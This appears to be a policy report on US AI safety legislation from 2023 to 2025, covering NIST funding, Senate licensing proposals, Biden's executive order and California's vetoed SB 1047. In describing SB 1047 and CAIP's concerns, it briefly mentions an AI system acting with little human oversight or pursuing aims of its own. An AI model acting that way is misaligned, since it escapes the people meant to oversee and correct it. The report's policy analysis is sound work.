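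*NIST Budget Update*, by NIST official Szakal (2024), gives the amounts that Congress provided, and the table below compares them with the authorised amounts in Sargent's report. The table separates earmarks, which are sums that members of Congress direct to particular projects, such as equipment for a university in their own state. Earmarks pass through NIST's budget but do not pay for its work.

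| Millions of dollars | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised for NIST | 1,551.5 | 1,651.6 |
| Appropriated, with earmarks | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 |
| Earmarks | 394.8 | 303.0 |
| Appropriated, without earmarks | 1,232.5 | 1,157.0 |
| Authorised for the laboratory account | 979.1 | 1,047.6 |
| Appropriated for laboratory programmes, without earmarks | 890.5 | 857.2 |

Counting earmarks, Congress gave NIST more than the authorised total in fiscal 2023. Without them, NIST got 21 per cent less than the authorised amount that year and 30 per cent less in fiscal 2024. The laboratory account, which pays for AI research and standards, was 9 per cent short in fiscal 2023 and 18 per cent short in fiscal 2024. CRA's *FY24 Budget Update* (2024) warns that earmarks make NIST's budget very hard to compare from year to year. The Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding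 Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific Competitiveness* puts the 2024 cut to core laboratory programmes at nearly $100 million, against $33 million in NIST's own figures. The larger number probably includes one-off supplementary money from the year before.

Members of both parties told reporters they regretted the 2024 cut. Lucas, who by then chaired the House science committee, called the funding levels disappointing but said the fiscal environment forced difficult decisions, according to FedScoop's *NSF, NIST appropriations cuts met with disappointment as Biden seeks increases*. Congress had capped spending for fiscal 2024 and 2025 in a deal to raise the federal debt limit. A Democratic committee aide told FedScoop that Congress had never cut the laboratory programmes before. A Republican Senate aide replied that the programmes still had more money than in fiscal 2022.

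Earlier acts, in 2007 and 2010, had authorised enough money to double NIST's laboratory and construction budgets, initially within seven years. But Sargent found that appropriations for those accounts rose by 42 per cent between fiscal 2006 and fiscal 2016. Advocates who win an authorisation for NIST should expect Congress to appropriate only part of it.

### Licensing reaches the Senate

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within six months senators were discussing much stronger measures. On 16 May 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Sen. John Kennedy asked what rules they would write. Altman said he would form an agency "that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and that could revoke those licences (Fox News, *OpenAI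 CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, 2023).

Sen. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared AI with nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he asked each witness whether AI needed its own agency. Altman and Marcus said yes. Montgomery said no because she wanted existing regulators to handle AI, though she allowed that some AI tools might need a licence. The largest companies therefore already disagreed about the central proposal at the hearing where it was received most warmly.

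None of the senators had a licensing bill to show the witnesses. Sen. Amy Klobuchar mentioned a bill on political advertisements that she and colleagues had just introduced. Two days later, Sen. Michael Bennet reintroduced a bill for a federal commission to oversee digital platforms, with new language covering AI, and in June three House members proposed a commission to study AI regulation. None of these bills would have required developers to get permission before releasing a model.

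In September, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, released the first written licensing proposal, a one-page framework. It called for an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, and gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, as an example (AGORA, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*). The body would also audit companies, and people harmed by AI could sue (Crowell, *Oversight of AI*). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that a licensing system would need definitions of its key elements, which a one-page framework could not supply. Blumenthal said he hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023), but the two senators had still not published one when Green-Lowe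 wrote in May 2025.

Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic majority leader, took a slower route. He and three other senators, one Democrat and two Republicans, held nine closed forums between September and December 2023, where senators heard from executives, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. Five months later the four published a "roadmap" for other members and their committees. *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, a detailed commentary published that month, notes that extreme risks were a topic for at most part of the last two forums. The roadmap's most concrete request was for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI innovation. It also endorsed the CREATE AI Act and more money for NIST, but included no bill of its own and no breakdown of the $32 billion.

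A full year after the hearing, the Senate's ambitious proposals therefore consisted of frameworks. Its modest proposals had become bills.

### An executive order in place of a statute

President Biden acted before Congress did, signing Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its strongest provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry. A company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to report to the Commerce Department on the training, the model's protection against theft and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them as well.

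These duties were binding on frontier developers and took effect within months, but they required only disclosure. Developers had to share their test results with the government without having to meet any particular standard, and the order gave nobody the power to block a release.

The order also required NIST to write guidelines for testing advanced models. Two days after Biden signed it, the Commerce Department announced that it would set up a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to do much of this work. Congress had not voted to create the institute and gave it no separate budget. A bipartisan group of lawmakers asked for $10 million for the institute on top of NIST's existing funds. In March 2024 Congress instead let NIST spend up to that amount from its shrinking laboratory budget, which could leave less money for other research.

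The institute still began its work. Americans for Responsible Innovation credits NIST with a consortium of nearly 300 organisations and voluntary agreements to test advanced models from leading laboratories. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the order's required reports quarterly, but it had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

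Biden used an executive order to impose in five months a duty that Congress did not pass in two years. But an order could not give the institute permanent legal authority or its own appropriation. Advocates who wanted those protections had to go back to Congress, and by then many Republicans saw the institute as part of Biden's AI policy.

### The modest bills of 2023 and 2024

The table lists the measures that people usually had in mind when they told CAIP to support something with a better chance of passing.

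| Measure | Lead sponsors | What it would have done | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act | Sens. Heinrich (D) and Young (R); Reps. Eshoo (D) and McCaul (R) | Establish NAIRR | Approved by a committee in each chamber in 2024 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Sens. Cantwell (D) and Young (R) | Write the AI Safety Institute into law | Approved by the Senate Commerce Committee, July 2024 |
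| AI Advancement and Reliability Act | Rep. Obernolte (R) | Establish a similar centre at NIST under another name | Approved by the House science committee, September 2024 |
| Nucleic Acid Screening Act | Rep. McCormick (R) | Provide $5 million for screening buyers of synthetic DNA | Approved by the House science committee, September 2024 |
| NIST's fiscal 2025 request | The Biden administration | Add $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing | Supported in full by the Senate Appropriations Committee |

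The DNA bill that Green-Lowe describes appears to be the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, and the table gives that act's sponsor and progress. None of the four bills got a floor vote in either chamber.

The CREATE AI Act had the clearest constituency of the four: university researchers. *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* called the text very light on details and described the roadmap's goal of including "all 50 states" as a likely invitation to spread money around. A bill that sends resources to every state should attract votes, and this one had sponsors from both parties in both chambers. But its failure would not have hurt universities immediately, because the executive order had also started a NAIRR pilot, which the National Science Foundation opened in January 2024 with donated and existing resources.

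The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table*, a clause-by-clause analysis by a group that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, found many differences between the two superficially similar institute bills. The Senate bill kept the name AI Safety Institute and required NIST to establish it within 90 days, while the House bill set no deadline and called the body the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The Senate bill would have let the institute appoint 30 staff under a special hiring power lasting until 2035. The House bill would have allowed 15 until 2029 and ended the whole programme six years after enactment. It authorised $10 million for the first year, whereas the Senate bill named no sum.

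The Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), went further on dangerous capabilities. It would have set up a programme for NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to test whether models could carry out cyberattacks on their own or help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Developers could have chosen whether to submit their models.

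Both bills stated that they gave the agency no enforcement authority. The House bill also barred federal and state governments from regulating a company on the basis of information the company gave NIST under the bill. This clause would probably have encouraged developers to cooperate. It would also have undercut the stepwise strategy, because if a developer told the centre about a dangerous capability, a regulator could not have used that information against the developer.

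The Future of Life Institute supported much of both bills but thought their reliance on voluntary cooperation would limit them. It also considered the staff limits extremely restrictive for research on such a fast-growing technology, and thought $10 million was not enough.

NIST's budget request was the smallest step because it needed no law beyond the annual spending bills. The $47.7 million would have let the AI Safety Institute and related programmes expand on the $10 million they had gathered for the institute in 2024. It was about 0.15 per cent of the $32 billion a year in Schumer's roadmap. The Senate committee agreed to NIST's whole request, while the House proposed giving the agency $83.5 million less than it had requested overall. The chambers did not settle the difference in 2024, and in December they passed a stopgap that funded agencies at roughly existing levels until March.

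### Bills with binding duties

A few senators did write binding duties into bills, and one of those bills got through committee. In November 2023 Sens. John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar introduced the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. It would have required companies that use AI in sensitive decisions to publish transparency reports, and developers of systems for critical infrastructure and similar uses to certify that they met federal testing standards. It would have regulated particular uses of AI without singling out the most capable models. The Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024 together with the more modest CREATE AI Act and Future of AI Innovation Act, but none of the three reached the Senate floor.

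In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent, published a two-page framework for regulating frontier developers to prevent the use of AI in biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. In December they turned it into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an AI safety office in the Commerce Department and required developers to put their most powerful models through a federal review of these risks before release. The bill would also have set security rules for developers and required checks on the customers of large data centres.

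This report classes the bill as ambitious because a government office would have had to approve a finished model before its release. Its scope was narrow, though. Green-Lowe criticised it for ignoring two dangers that CAIP's model law covered: that an AI system might pursue aims of its own, and that it might upset the balance of power between countries. The narrower scope may have made the bill easier for national security conservatives to accept. But its sponsors introduced it on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before the Congress ended and Romney retired. No committee had time to consider it, so its failure is almost no evidence of how much support it might have won.

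### Why the "likely to pass" bills did not pass

Green-Lowe attributes the inaction to wars, leadership fights, budget disputes and a presidential election that distracted Congress. The count of enacted laws supports him. The Congress that sat from January 2023 to January 2025 enacted 274 laws, about a quarter fewer than the 362 enacted by the previous Congress. Members introduced more than 16,000 bills, and fewer than 2% became law.

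That rate is a poor guide to the AI package's prospects, though. In any Congress, members introduce thousands of bills to make a point or please a constituency, without expecting them to advance. Bills with sponsors from both parties and a committee's approval normally do much better than average. A decline of a quarter in the number of laws enacted would make each bill in the package less likely to pass, but would not by itself explain why all of them failed.

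The same Congress acted quickly on technology when its leaders wanted to. In March 2024 House members introduced a bill to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell the video app TikTok or lose access to the American market. The House passed it eight days later, and a revised version became law in April as part of a foreign aid package. The law was binding and ByteDance fought it hard, but supporters could present it as a defence against China, which made it easier to pass than a research programme that few considered urgent. Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule and had endorsed the CREATE AI Act in his roadmap, but he did not bring it to a vote.

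Distraction explains the budget results least well. Congress has to pass spending bills every year, and in March 2024 it considered NIST and decided to cut the agency's laboratory programmes, under spending limits that both parties had accepted. More attention would have helped only if members had been willing to take money from something else.

Opposition to the AI Safety Institute also mattered. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from a think tank that favours light regulation, describes a heated debate in that Congress over what regulatory powers, if any, the institute should have. Both institute bills ruled out enforcement powers, but an opponent who believed that a weak institute would grow into a strong regulator still had good reason to stop it early. Advocates of the stepwise strategy also predict this growth, and arguing for it persuasively makes their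 first step look less harmless to opponents.

A single senator who shared that suspicion could delay or stop a bill. Because floor time is scarce, Senate leaders pass most uncontroversial bills by asking whether anyone objects. One objection forces them either to spend days on the bill or to drop it. In December 2023 Hawley used this procedure to try to pass a short bill, introduced with Blumenthal in June, that would have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230. Sen. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee and a public critic of Biden's approach to AI, objected, and the bill stopped there. Senators often raise objections privately, so it is hard to tell how much this procedure contributed to each modest bill's failure. But broad support, which Green-Lowe offered as a reason to expect the bills to pass, was not enough in the Senate. They also needed either no determined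 opponents or a leader willing to spend floor time on them.

After the November 2024 election, Republicans had even less reason to compromise. They had promised in their platform to repeal Biden's executive order, and they were about to control both chambers and the presidency. Passing an institute bill in December would have made permanent a body that Biden's administration had created, just before their own president could decide what to do with it. The year's defence act passed without the CREATE AI Act or either institute bill, despite the letter CAIP had organised in November.

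The explanations fit different bills. Spending caps explain NIST's budget, and disagreement over the institute explains much of the difficulty the two institute bills faced. CAIP's account best fits the CREATE AI Act and the DNA bill, since both had few open opponents and no leader who made them a priority. R Street concluded that narrow measures had the best chance in the short term, because large bills attract disputes over liability and state law, as federal privacy bills had for years. That argument explains why a comprehensive AI act would have struggled, but not why a $5 million biosecurity bill also failed.

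### Was spring 2023 a lost window?

Green-Lowe argues more broadly that the AI safety movement wasted an opportunity in spring 2023, when warnings from figures such as Altman and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio threw Congress into a panic. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window had opened, but Green-Lowe says the movement had no concrete policy to offer and no political network to promote one.

The claim about preparation is accurate. The May hearing produced praise for licensing but no bill text to vote on. CAIP itself began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, and it published the first edition of its model law in April 2024. Hawley and Blumenthal took four months to produce a one-page proposal. By contrast, the officials who wanted a stronger drug law in the 1930s had been revising a complete bill for four years when the sulfanilamide poisonings occurred.

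There is also good evidence that opinion later moved against regulation. R Street contrasts the 2023 hearing with a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025, where Cruz and many other senators focused on beating China. Altman testified again, and this time he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Political conditions for licensing were clearly better in 2023.

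Even under better conditions, a prepared bill might still have failed. Republicans controlled the House from January 2023. Their leaders were negotiating over the debt limit in May, and in October their own members removed the speaker, which left the chamber unable to pass laws for three weeks. A licensing bill would also have needed 60 votes in the Senate, where support for the idea had been strongest in one subcommittee. Hawley and Blumenthal's Section 230 bill was short, had sponsors from both parties and was ready in June, yet it failed at the first objection. It is only a rough comparison, because it dealt with liability rather than licences and its sponsors waited until December to ask for a vote.

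Altman's support would have been uncertain too. He endorsed licensing in principle, without having to accept a threshold, a fee, a deadline or a regulator's right to refuse. A written bill would have required him to take a position on those details while senators and reporters were paying attention, and Congress would have learned how strong the industry's support was. He might have backed the bill, which would have put pressure on his competitors, or he might have raised objections two years earlier than he did.

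The opportunity to legislate also lasted longer than Green-Lowe's account suggests. Senators were still holding forums on AI in December 2023, so a group that started drafting on the day of the May hearing would have had about seven months to produce a usable text. The Biden administration wrote a detailed reporting duty for frontier developers in less time. Congress might have accepted the same duty as a separate bill, since it required little money and no new agency or licences. Republican control of the House makes even this doubtful, but such a bill was a more realistic goal for 2023 than a licensing system, and a new president could not have revoked the resulting law on his first day in office.

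## 2024 in California: SB 1047 and its veto

While Congress left its AI bills unfinished, California's legislature passed one that would have placed binding duties on frontier developers. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), lists three advocacy groups as co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

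SB 1047 had thresholds, deadlines and penalties, unlike the licensing ideas that US senators discussed in 2023. Its history therefore shows how companies, legislators and a governor react to an ambitious measure with specific terms.

### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered a new version of such a model if the further training, known as fine-tuning, took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. No model in use that summer had reached the main threshold, according to Werbach's *SB 1047* (2024), a commentary by a Wharton School professor. State officials would have had to update the computing thresholds by January 2027 and every year after that, but the dollar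 amounts would have risen only with inflation.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

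Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The bill required the protocol to describe the tests for critical harm, the safeguards, and the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down, and to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would have had to publish a copy with trade secrets and other sensitive details removed, and give the state attorney general the full version on request.

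SB 1047 required the developer to assess, before release, whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer made that judgement, and the attorney general could challenge it in court. No official had to approve the model first, so the bill did not create a licence.

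Other provisions would have helped the attorney general enforce the bill. Developers would have needed an independent auditor to check their compliance every year from 2026 and a senior executive to sign an annual statement of compliance. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. The bill would have protected employees from retaliation for taking concerns to the state, and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

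If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, the limits would be about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how the developer compared with others making similar models.

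The bill also contained a modest measure, a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The plan would have taken effect only if a later budget act funded it.

### What the amendments changed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions between March and August. The table compares the earliest, which the Judiciary Committee analysed, with the bill that passed.

| | Text of 20 March 2024 | Text that passed in August |
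|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance on common benchmarks | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs |
| Main safety duty | Certify that the developer can reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, or adopt safeguards | Take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm |
| False certification | Perjury, a crime | No criminal penalty for perjury |
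| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division to review certifications and issue standards | The attorney general, with a nine-member board to approve another agency's rules |
| Audits | "As appropriate" | Independent audit every year from 2026 |
| Prices | Publish a uniform price schedule for access to the model | No such duty |

Most of these changes made the bill easier for developers to accept, but the annual audit made it stronger.

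Wiener announced the most important concessions on 15 August. They dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, removed the criminal penalties for perjury and set the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. They also narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. The August text replaced an earlier requirement of "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with one of "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. Werbach thought the two phrases meant much the same but that a court might have read the first as a stronger duty. He also wrote that the cloud-computing rules had been removed, but the final text kept the customer checks.

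Anthropic, a frontier developer that the bill would have regulated, shifted its position more than any other company. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) recounts that Anthropic proposed amendments, Wiener accepted some of them, and the company then gave the bill measured support. Anthropic said that its work with biological and cyber experts pointed to serious misuse within perhaps one to three years. Critics had at first persuaded Werbach that the bill was vague and unnecessary. He still suspected that fears of catastrophe would prove overblown, but he came to support the amended version as a reasonable precaution under uncertainty.

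Google, Meta and OpenAI did not come round. Some of the bill's own supporters, meanwhile, complained that the amendments had left a watered-down compromise.

### The coalition on each side

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Elon Musk and Anthropic as cautious supporters. Musk, whose company xAI trains large models, had called for AI regulation for years, so the amendments may have made little difference to him. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell also backed the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Bengio called it "a bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that developers would write their own protocols.

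The bill's opponents included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and prominent researchers such as Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li. Some of them objected to regulating models at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued that safety depends on how people deploy a system, so safeguards on the underlying model have limited effect. Werbach accepted the premise but argued that limited safeguards are still worth having, and that a state can supervise a few rich developers far more easily than everyone who uses their models.

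Li raised a different objection, about models that developers release for anyone to download and modify. She warned that other companies and universities would hesitate to build on a model that its developer could shut down. The final text addressed much of this objection by applying the shutdown requirement only to models and copies that the developer controlled. The requirement would not have covered a university running its own copy, but a company using the model through the developer's servers could still have lost access.

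Supporters said that the bill turned promises into law. Most leading developers had already made voluntary commitments to test their models, at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both sets of commitments but opposed the bill, which suggests that audits, penalties and a court's judgement of reasonable care would have added to what they had promised.

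Unusually, members of Congress from California then intervened in the state's debate. In August, eight House Democrats wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking him to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker, published a statement against it the day after Wiener announced his amendments. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued that the science of AI safety was too undeveloped for the bill's requirements. She wanted legislators to deal with demonstrable risks such as misinformation, discrimination and job losses. Wiener replied that other bills covered many of those.

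Anna Eshoo, who led the CREATE AI Act in the House, was another of the eight. Her support for research funding did not extend to binding duties, even in the same year. The members' opposition also made it easier for Newsom, a Democrat, to defend a veto within his own party.

### The votes

The state Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 30 to 9. FastDemocracy's legislative tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), also shows 48 votes in favour in the Assembly, but Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports 41 to 9. Engadget's figure is probably an early count, since Assembly members can add their votes after a roll call.

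Two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted for the bill in the Assembly. Their votes give some support to the description of the bill as bipartisan, but all four of its sponsors were Democrats, and Democrats held large majorities in both chambers.

Senate votes against the bill rose from one to nine even as amendments weakened it. The most likely explanation is that few people outside Sacramento were paying attention in May, and that by August companies, investors and members of Congress had been lobbying for weeks. The concessions may have prevented larger losses, but they did not restore near-unanimous support in the Senate.

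### The governor's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he objected that it selected models by their cost and computing power and left out smaller, specialised ones that might be equally dangerous. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

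Newsom still accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that the state needed enforceable penalties. He rejected OpenAI's argument that only the federal government should handle national security risks. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing.

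Newsom was right that the bill would have missed dangerous small models, and state officials could not have corrected this, because the $100 million threshold was fixed in the statute. The March version would have covered a cheaper model if it performed as well as the largest ones. Wiener dropped that provision while trying to reassure smaller companies, and Newsom then objected to the narrower coverage. Even the March version would probably have missed a specialised model that was weak at everything except biology.

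The two main objections are hard to satisfy together. Covering small models would bring in more companies, including the startups that opponents said they were protecting. Limiting the law to high-risk uses would exempt a developer until somebody used its model that way, so the law could not easily stop a developer from releasing a model that helps people make weapons.

Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, did not believe that Newsom found the bill insufficiently comprehensive, and thought it more likely that he had made a political calculation under heavy lobbying. Newsom's private reasons are unknown, but he had publicly expressed concern about economic effects. Earlier in September, he told a conference held by the software company Salesforce that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", CBS News reported.

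In his veto message, Newsom cited the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing at NIST as evidence that experts were already at work. Advocates of ambitious laws worry that politicians will use voluntary bodies as a reason to postpone binding rules, as Newsom did here. But he might have vetoed the bill anyway, since he also cited his own agencies' studies, and SB 1047 required developers to consider the institute's guidance, so its drafters expected the voluntary standards and the binding law to work together.

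### Did the bill ask for too much?

Within weeks, two think tanks advised advocates to ask for less, but disagreed about how much less. In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Kohler and Klaus (2024) blamed part of the conflict on the original draft. They wrote that its perjury penalties were arguably unnecessary and that its unfamiliar legal language alarmed people who work with openly released models. They advised supporters to tailor later bills to avoid such fights while still requiring transparency and diligence, and they saw value in independent audits. They also noted that developers already owe reasonable care under general negligence law, so the final bill mostly clarified an existing duty.

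Bailey (2024), in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, favoured a much more modest approach. He thought it wrong to regulate a general-purpose technology instead of its high-risk uses, and he called for research, greater transparency and more effort to build consensus. He also argued that slowing AI development could harm people by delaying progress on drugs and rare diseases. He compared the bill's liability provisions to penalising carmakers for accidents involving their vehicles. But courts do hold carmakers liable when a defective design causes an accident, and carmakers must also meet binding federal safety standards. A duty of reasonable care is closer to that arrangement than to liability for every crash.

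The August amendments partly test the advice to narrow the bill, because Wiener had already removed most of what Kohler and Klaus objected to. He gained Anthropic's support, which mattered because one regulated company could then contradict its rivals' claim that the bill was unworkable. The other large developers, the members of Congress and the governor were not won over. The concessions may have come too late, after opponents had formed their positions on earlier drafts, in which case the advice would apply to the first draft of the next bill.

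In the 30 days before the veto, Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills, which he described as regulating specific, known risks. That record favours the narrow approach, but those bills required less of frontier developers than SB 1047 did, so it does not show that he would have signed a narrower version of SB 1047.

### How close did it come?

Supporters could draw a more hopeful lesson. A legislature had approved binding duties on frontier developers in under seven months, over the opposition of some of the world's richest companies, and the bill lacked only the governor's signature. That account is procedurally accurate. The vote also showed that an American legislature would pass such a law, at a time when Congress had not brought even its weaker bills to a floor vote.

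Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 Assembly members and 27 senators. SB 1047 had passed with three more votes than that in the Senate but six fewer in the Assembly. The legislature did not override the veto by its 30 November deadline, and it had not overridden any veto since 1979. Some legislators may also have voted for the bill because they expected Newsom to stop it, which would have let them please its supporters without burdening the industry. If so, the vote count overstates how many legislators wanted the bill to become law.

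Supporters also could not assume that Congress would pass a similar bill. SB 1047 needed simple majorities in chambers that one party dominated, whereas a federal bill would have needed 60 votes in a closely divided Senate.

The polls seemed to strengthen the hopeful reading, and Werbach wrote that they showed consistently strong support. The AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, ran three polls in California in July and August 2024 and found between 59 and 70 per cent in favour. It told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions, but it did not mention any costs.

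A poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found almost the opposite, with 28 per cent in support and 46 per cent opposed. The Chamber told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency to decide how companies could develop AI, and described fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups. It added that some people expected companies to leave California. Much of that description was misleading, since a small startup could not have spent $100 million training a model, and the August amendments removed the proposed regulator.

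Both questions pushed respondents towards the pollster's preferred answer, so neither reliably measures support. But the gap of more than 30 points suggests that most Californians had no firm opinion of SB 1047 and reacted to the description they had just read. They probably liked the idea of safety testing. That is useful to a campaign, but it is weaker than the support that would make a governor fear how voters would react to a veto.

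### Did the fight cost goodwill?

A more pessimistic view is that SB 1047 hardened the industry's opposition and used up goodwill that a milder bill might have needed. The events of August offer some support for this view. Companies and investors with little experience fighting AI safety bills learned to do it together, and Democrats interested in AI policy publicly opposed the bill.

Sam Altman asked the US Senate for licensing in May 2023, but fifteen months later his company, OpenAI, opposed SB 1047, which required no licence. OpenAI said that it objected to a state handling national security. The bill may simply have shown what the company would accept once a duty was specific and close to becoming law, rather than turning it against regulation, as advocates might conclude. If so, a milder opening bill would have postponed the disagreement.

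Other evidence from 2024 counts against a general loss of goodwill. Anthropic became more supportive of SB 1047 during the debate. In September, two weeks after the final vote in Sacramento, Lofgren's committee in the House approved the bill for an AI centre at NIST, so the dispute had not turned the committee against modest measures. In December, Mitt Romney and his colleagues still introduced their bill for federal review before release, which went further than SB 1047.

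At the end of 2024, it was unclear whether Newsom would sign a weaker bill from the same senator. He had left the possibility open in his veto message by promising to work with the legislature on regulation. In 2025 he signed such a bill, SB 53, a transparency law.

### The expert group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted outside experts to help the state develop safeguards for advanced AI (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The best known was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had campaigned against SB 1047 and whose AI company, World Labs, had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024). She worked with Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice and the president of the Carnegie Endowment, which had published Kohler and Klaus's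 advice. The group could recommend a policy for frontier models but had no power to impose one.

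## 2025: the arguments for each strategy

Advocates of AI safety law had to start again in January 2025 because the federal bills had died, SB 1047 had been vetoed and Biden's executive order had been revoked. Over the following months, several groups explained in writing what they wanted from legislators and why.

CAIP published its fullest defence of an ambitious bill in May. Green-Lowe wrote it as an appeal for donations, so he had an incentive to present CAIP's work as distinctive and neglected. But he stated assumptions that most lobbyists keep to themselves, which makes his argument easier to check.

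### CAIP's case for binding rules

Green-Lowe first argued that CAIP would make more difference by working on mandatory audits, since he expected the NIST and NAIRR bills to pass without its help and few other groups would ask for audits. This is an argument about counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens with a campaign and what would have happened without it. By this reasoning, working on a bill that is certain to pass is as poor a use of an advocate's time as working on one that has no chance of passing.

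The reasoning is sound, but CAIP's own experience weakens one of its premises by showing that modest bills can be neglected too. Green-Lowe called it "pretty insane" that nobody else had endorsed the DNA screening bill of 2024. Finding three more endorsers for that bill might have achieved more than holding another meeting about audits. The two bills to establish an AI institute at NIST also had active opponents in 2024, so their passage was less certain than he assumed.

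Second, he argued that voluntary standards cannot restrain companies in a race. AI developers face pressure from investors and rivals to release products quickly, and he thought it extremely unlikely that all of them would accept the same standard. A single holdout could still release something catastrophic. Even if every company signed, at least one would probably find a reason to break the agreement. He cited OpenAI, which he said had abandoned a promise to devote 20 per cent of its computing to safety research and had paid no financial penalty.

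This argument works best for harms that one reckless developer could cause alone, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. For ordinary faults, a standard that most companies follow still protects most users. Voluntary standards can also gain legal force over time. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care might treat a widely used NIST standard as evidence of what care requires, and a legislature can later make the same text compulsory.

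Green-Lowe expected state laws to work somewhat better than promises but doubted they would last. The federal government could override them or pressure state officials, as California's members of Congress had done over SB 1047. States were also short of money. He noted that Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, while the whole civil division of California's justice department had $20 million. The comparison is rough because neither sum was for AI alone.

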